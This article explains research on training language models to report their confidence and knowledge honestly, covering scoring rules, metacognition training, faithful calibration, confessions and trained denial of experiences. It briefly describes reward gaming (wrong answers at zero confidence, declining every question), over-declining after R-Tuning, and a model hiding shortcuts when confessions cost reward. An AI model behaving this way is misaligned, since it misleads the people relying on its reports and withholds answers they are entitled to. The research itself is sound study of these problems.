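Many tests of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that under this grading, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". If a model's best guess at an obscure novelist's birthplace has a 5% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.05 points on average and declining to answer scores zero.

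Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a declined question. Two models each know 70 of the 100 answers. The first declines the other 30 questions and scores 70. The second guesses on them, gets six right by luck and scores 76. The second ranks higher, although it gives 24 wrong answers and the first gives none. If developers also use this score as a reward in training, they train the model to guess.

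### Making a wrong answer cost something

One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and tell the model how many. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with a chance p of being right has an expected score of

p − k(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3 and abstaining scores 0, a 60% guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An 80% guess has an expected score of 0.2, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The instructions have to state the penalty for a wrong answer because the right choice depends on it. With a penalty of 1 instead of 3, the 60% guess would be worth making.

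The model can benefit from the threshold only if it can distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 60% chance on each of 50 others. If it answers only the first group, it scores 30 on average. If it can't distinguish the groups, it scores 0 on average whether it answers everything or nothing.

A threshold also hides how far a model's confidence exceeds it, since a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer. Researchers can get this information by asking the model to state its confidence as a number and rewarding it for stating the right number.

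### Why honesty pays under a squared penalty

A scoring rule gives a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Damani and colleagues (2025) built one into the reward for training language models:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

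p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore gets the highest reward, p², by reporting its true chance of being correct. At p = 0.6, the reward is 0.36 if the model reports 0.6 and 0.20 if it reports 1.

If training rewarded only accurate confidence, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The full formula also rewards correct answers, so this strategy earns 0, less than the 0.36 for an honest attempt.

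The form of the penalty also matters. If it were the absolute difference between q and c, without the square, a model with p = 0.6 would score 0.12 on average by reporting its true confidence and 0.20 by claiming certainty, so it would be rewarded for exaggerating. With a logarithmic penalty, honest reporting gives the highest average score for any given answer, but the penalty is so severe that an honest 60% answer would score about −0.07. The model would then score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

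A proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and discrimination, but a model can gain a lot from calibration alone. Suppose it is right 60% of the time and always claims certainty, for an average reward of 0.20. If it learns to say "60%" every time, its average rises to 0.36, although its confidence still doesn't indicate which answers are right. If half its answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 30% chance, learning to tell them apart would raise the average only to 0.45. Most of the improvement, 0.16 of 0.25, would therefore come from changing the single number the model reports for every answer.

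### Asking twice, in separate conversations

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train discrimination directly. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer, so the model was not judging an answer it had already written. *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab, gives an example of the problem, in which a model names New York as the capital of the United States and, when asked separately, says it knows the capital.

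Their main measure is

d′type2 = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often the model answers "yes, I know" to questions it gets right, and F is how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model scores 1.05 if it answers "yes" to 70% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, but 0 if it answers "yes" to 90% of both, regardless of its accuracy.

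In training, the model earned 2 points for a right answer with a confidence report of "yes", nothing for a wrong answer with a "yes", and 1 point for a "no" whether the answer was right or wrong. If its chance of being right is p, "yes" earns 2p points on average and "no" always earns 1, so "yes" earns more on average when p is above 50%.

Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of the usual training methods, which adjust a model's weights by calculating how each one affects the error. In each of 750 rounds, they made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to all the weights, and scored each copy on 256 pairs of questions. They then moved the weights towards the copies that had done well:

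θ_new = θ + α × average of (Fᵢεᵢ)

Here θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α sets the size of the step.

The table shows the results on TriviaQA, the set of trivia questions they used for training, with separate questions for the test.

| Model | d′type2 before | d′type2 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
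| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

Accuracy rose in four models, probably because the reward also favoured right answers, and fell by one point in the smallest. Since d′type2 does not correct for performance, some of the four models' gain in discrimination could come from better answers. The smallest model is the clearest case, because its discrimination improved greatly without any gain in accuracy.

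When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match between the two replies, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. Its self-reports were almost perfect, but its accuracy was near zero. With smaller training steps, it still answered some questions, but its accuracy fell to 35.7%.

The evolution strategy was better than the alternatives, but not essential. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, generates several replies to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. It raised the smallest model's d′type2 to 0.70, but took about four times as much computing time.

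### Does the skill transfer?

Without further training, the smallest model's d′type2 also rose on three other sets of factual questions, for example from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA. The gains were smaller in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, where the model got fewer than 10% of the answers right. On science questions that require reasoning, d′type2 rose only from 0.08 to 0.22. Park and colleagues point out that people often can't tell whether they can solve a problem until they have started on it.

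The researchers also tried a single prompt that allowed the model to reply "I don't know", a format they had not used in training. The 3B model's decisions to answer or decline matched its actual success 78.1% of the time, up from 59.9% before training. The training had therefore taught the model more than how to say "yes" or "no" to one particular question.

None of these tests rules out that the models had learned which questions look hard, because a rare name suggests a hard question in any trivia set, in any language and under any prompt.

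An experiment with invented facts addresses this better. Park and colleagues taught the smallest Qwen model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on the full set from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then applied their method using only TriviaQA. On the fictional questions, d′type2 rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while accuracy barely changed, at 51.1%. If the two halves were alike, no one could tell from the questions alone which ones the model had studied, so its confidence reports must have drawn on some trace left by learning the answers.

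That trace may be recognition of the question rather than knowledge of the answer, since the model had studied the two together. The training also improved the model's discrimination between known and unknown facts, but the share of its "yes" and "no" replies that matched its success fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, because its overall readiness to say "yes" no longer suited the new material.

### Better calibration with little better monitoring

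Park and colleagues also tested two existing methods with other aims. One, calibration fine-tuning, trains a model to state confidence that matches its accuracy. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The table compares this error with the area under the type-2 curve, which measures discrimination.

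| Model | Calibration error, before and after calibration tuning | Area before | Area after calibration tuning | Area after the evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.4% → 7.8% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 73.3% → 2.1% | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% → 3.7% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Calibration tuning removed nearly all of the calibration error but improved discrimination by only three or four hundredths. A user would notice a large change, because the model would give sensible percentages instead of sounding sure of everything, but those percentages would be only slightly better for identifying which answers to doubt.

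R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions outside its knowledge, gave an even more lopsided result. Average precision, its own measure, rose from 14.7% to 92.8%, but d′type2 fell from 0.44 to −0.24 and accuracy fell from 43.0% to 21.2%. A developer who checked only how well a model met its training goal could therefore miss that its separate reports of what it knew had become misleading.

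### Matching the facts or matching the model's own uncertainty

All the rewards described so far depend on whether an answer is right. Researchers can instead train a model to report how consistently it gives the same answer. Suppose a model has learned the wrong date for a battle and gives that date every time. If it reports 95% confidence, that figure matches its consistency even though the date is wrong. If another model gives four different dates on four attempts and reports 95% confidence each time, it misreports its uncertainty every time, even on an attempt when the date is right.

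*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes factual calibration, in which a model's stated confidence matches the facts, from faithful calibration, in which it matches the model's own uncertainty. The researchers trained mainly for faithful calibration. To measure a model's uncertainty about a sentence in its answer, they had it answer the same question 20 more times, and another model judged whether each new answer was consistent with the sentence. Unclear cases counted as half, so if 12 answers agree, 4 are unclear and 4 conflict, the model's own confidence is 0.7.

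Liu and colleagues, who work at Yale and Google, used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models first learned to write a number between 0 and 1 after each sentence. Then came reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions about such things as who directed a film or where someone was born. The main reward for a reply was the average over its sentences of

1 − (s − g)²

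where s is the stated confidence and g is the measured one. It had a weight of 12. Being right had a weight of only 1, as did confidence that matched the facts, and the rest of the reward was for keeping to the format.

Their new idea was to have the model also judge its own report. After each reply, they asked how sure it was that its stated confidence matched its real confidence. They compared this prediction with the share of sentences where the two numbers really were within 0.1 of each other:

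Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a reply's main reward was above average, they multiplied that part of the training signal by 1 + Z. For example, if half the sentences are within 0.1 and the model predicts that 90% are, Z is 0.84 and the signal is multiplied by 1.84. A perfect prediction would double it.

The table shows averages over ten sets of questions. A faithfulness score of 1 means that stated and measured confidence always match. A model would score about 0.5 if its stated confidence were unrelated to its own uncertainty.

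| Model and training | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% |
| with self-judgement added | 0.84 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 0.54 | 55% |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% |
| with self-judgement added | 0.83 | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, but neither had been trained for this task. They were only prompted to hedge when unsure, and another model converted their hedges into numbers.

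Neither trained model was less accurate than the original, but this depended on the choice of training questions. Liu and colleagues used the questions where the model rated its own hedging most and least honest. When they chose questions at random, Qwen's accuracy fell to 23%.

The models had learned from one kind of question, yet they scored at least 0.81 on all ten sets, including mathematics and science. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the models had already seen examples of their measured confidence on every kind of question in the test. To learn the format, they had practised on 200 questions from each set, with the measured confidence written after each sentence.

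The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is also hard to interpret. Models given ordinary training often wrote gibberish in place of properly marked confidence, which may explain part of that method's low score with Qwen. The new method also boosts above-average replies even when the self-judgement is poor. A prediction off by 50 percentage points still multiplies the signal by 1.75. To find out whether the self-judgement matters, a researcher would have to compare the method with one that gives all above-average replies the same boost.

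Training that brings a model's confidence closer to the facts does not necessarily make it a more accurate report of the model's own state. In Llama, the measured confidence matched the facts better after ordinary reinforcement learning (Brier score 0.20) than after the new method (0.26; lower is better). A doctor asking about a drug dose needs confidence that matches the facts, while a researcher studying whether a model reports its own states accurately needs confidence that matches those states.

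Even a perfect faithfulness score would not show that the model had used its own uncertainty, because it could have relied on how rare a name is, which probably also predicts inconsistent answers. The prompt described the models as having perfect privileged access to their own confidence, but that description could not give them such access.

Liu and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite each reply with hedges that suited the first model's numerical confidence and the intended reader. Human judges preferred the results to those of an earlier method about 96% of the time, finding them more natural, varied and helpful. The second model received no information about the first one's uncertainty except the number. A system can therefore add good phrasing afterwards without changing its monitoring.

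### Training explanations and confessions

Researchers can easily train a model to report its confidence because they can check whether its answers are correct. Training it to explain how it works is harder because they first need to know the right explanation. Li and colleagues (2025) used interpretability methods to find these explanations. For example, researchers can remove part of a prompt, record whether the model's answer changes, and train the model to say whether that part mattered. The trained models could answer new questions of this kind, and a model's explanations of its own workings were generally better than other models' explanations of them.

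This training checks the explanation against the process rather than against what people would find plausible. If the same training worked for arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Haiku might describe its rough estimate and its last-digit path instead of claiming to have carried the 1. The model's advantage over other models also suggests that it has privileged access to its own process. But the explanations can only be as good as the methods that supply the training answers, so if a method misses part of a computation, the model will learn to leave it out too.

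OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a separate confession after its answer, reporting whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. If admitting a shortcut lowered the model's total reward, training would teach it to hide shortcuts. In tests designed to expose bad behaviour, the model often admitted what it had done wrong, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

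These tests mostly verified conduct, such as whether the model broke an instruction. Someone who read the whole record could often have written the same confession, so confessions are weak evidence of introspection. They are still useful for supervision, because a short admission is quicker to read than a long record. A confession about a motive would be harder to verify. A model that admits to skipping a test "to save time" may be right that it skipped the test but may be inventing the reason.

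### Trained denial

Training can presumably also make self-reports less truthful. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, independent researcher DeTure (2026) argues that developers have done this by teaching models to deny having preferences or experiences. DeTure examined 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each one, the model chose a creative writing prompt "purely for your own enjoyment", wrote a response, and then described and rated the quality of its thinking during the exercise.

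Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations when asked to choose a prompt, and denied having experiences in 18.0% when asked to reflect. Llama models almost never denied either, while Qwen 3.5 models denied both 82% to 95% of the time. GPT-5.1 made a denial in 5% of conversations at the first stage and 85% at the last.

These language models all learned from large amounts of human writing. It seems much more likely that their developers trained them differently than that Qwen models lack experiences that Llama models have. However, DeTure inferred the training from the models' behaviour and did not examine how any developer trained them. Models from one developer might also share a habit because they share data, even if no one intended it.

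DeTure goes further and calls the denials misrepresentation, because the models choose prompts when asked. This assumes that choosing shows the kind of preference the model denied, but a chess program that chooses moves could truthfully deny enjoying them. DeTure acknowledges having no way to know whether any model is conscious, and says the benchmark measures whether self-reports are coherent, not whether they are accurate.

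The argument also leaves out that training can produce claims of experience as well as denials. A model's claim that it enjoyed writing a poem could be as ungrounded as another model's denial, since human writing is full of such claims. If training can take a model from almost never making these claims to almost always making them, its claims and denials are equally poor guides to its experience.

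DeTure's scoring penalizes expressions of uncertainty, the same fault that Kalai and colleagues found in tests of knowledge. A model loses a full point for a denial, half a point for expressing uncertainty and nothing for going along with the question. On the public ranking, a model that always says it can't tell whether it has experiences scores 50 out of 100, and one that always describes them scores 100. Since nobody knows the right answer, expressing uncertainty may well be the most truthful reply.

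DeTure also cites as evidence the themes that models chose to write about when they denied having preferences, such as libraries of unwritten prompts, thresholds and "the pause between heartbeats". He had a language model analyse 100 of these choices, and it described them as a portrait of a self. But such themes are common in imaginative writing, and the study did not compare them with what people choose. The models that denied having preferences chose themes related to consciousness in 31% of cases, compared with 53% for the other models. DeTure also credits Claude as a co-author, although Claude models were among those tested.

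DeTure's most serious claim is that a model trained to deny its own states cannot be trusted to report on anything else. DeTure cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful or hostile replies on unrelated topics about 20% of the time. But a denial of consciousness may be true, whereas insecure code is plainly harmful. DeTure does not test the claim, but proposes checking whether models that deny more also give less faithful accounts of their reasoning. Some related evidence comes from experiments with injected concepts, where training a model to refuse requests makes it report fewer of the injections it could detect.

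### Telling a better monitor from better phrasing

Changing the phrasing can raise or lower a model's stated confidence, but it can't add information about which answers are right. Researchers can compare the trained model with the original after correcting the original's numbers, for example by changing every "99%" to "70%" and every "90%" to "40%". This correction can completely repair calibration without changing the area under the type-2 curve. If training does no better than the correction, it has improved only the phrasing. By this standard, the evolution strategy improved the confidence signal, but calibration tuning improved it only slightly.

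More accurate confidence reports may still come from knowledge about the questions. Binder and colleagues' comparison with a second model can test for this. If a second model that learns from the same record of right and wrong answers predicts the first model's errors equally well, the first model's warnings may be useful, but they need not depend on what it knows when it answers.

The most direct test is to change what the model knows after its confidence training ends. Park and colleagues taught the fictional facts before that training, so a stricter version would reverse the order. Researchers could invent 200 people, teach the model the birthplaces of 100, and mention the other 100 just as often without giving their birthplaces. They would then ask the model whether it knows each person's birthplace, with no further training on confidence.

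A model that had learned only to sound cautious would be equally cautious about both groups, while one that relied on familiar names would be equally confident about both and would invent 100 birthplaces. Only a model whose report depends on whether it knows the fact would say "yes" to the first group and "no" to the second. If researchers then erased some of the birthplaces from its weights, its answers about those people should change from "yes" to "no".

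Researchers can make the same comparison inside the model. Kumaran and colleagues changed how often Gemma declined to answer by adding a pattern for confidence to its activations. Applying the same change before and after confidence training would show whether the training had strengthened the link between that internal state and the confidence the model reports. If the stated percentages shifted by the same amount both times, the training would not have changed that link, even if the percentages seemed more sensible.
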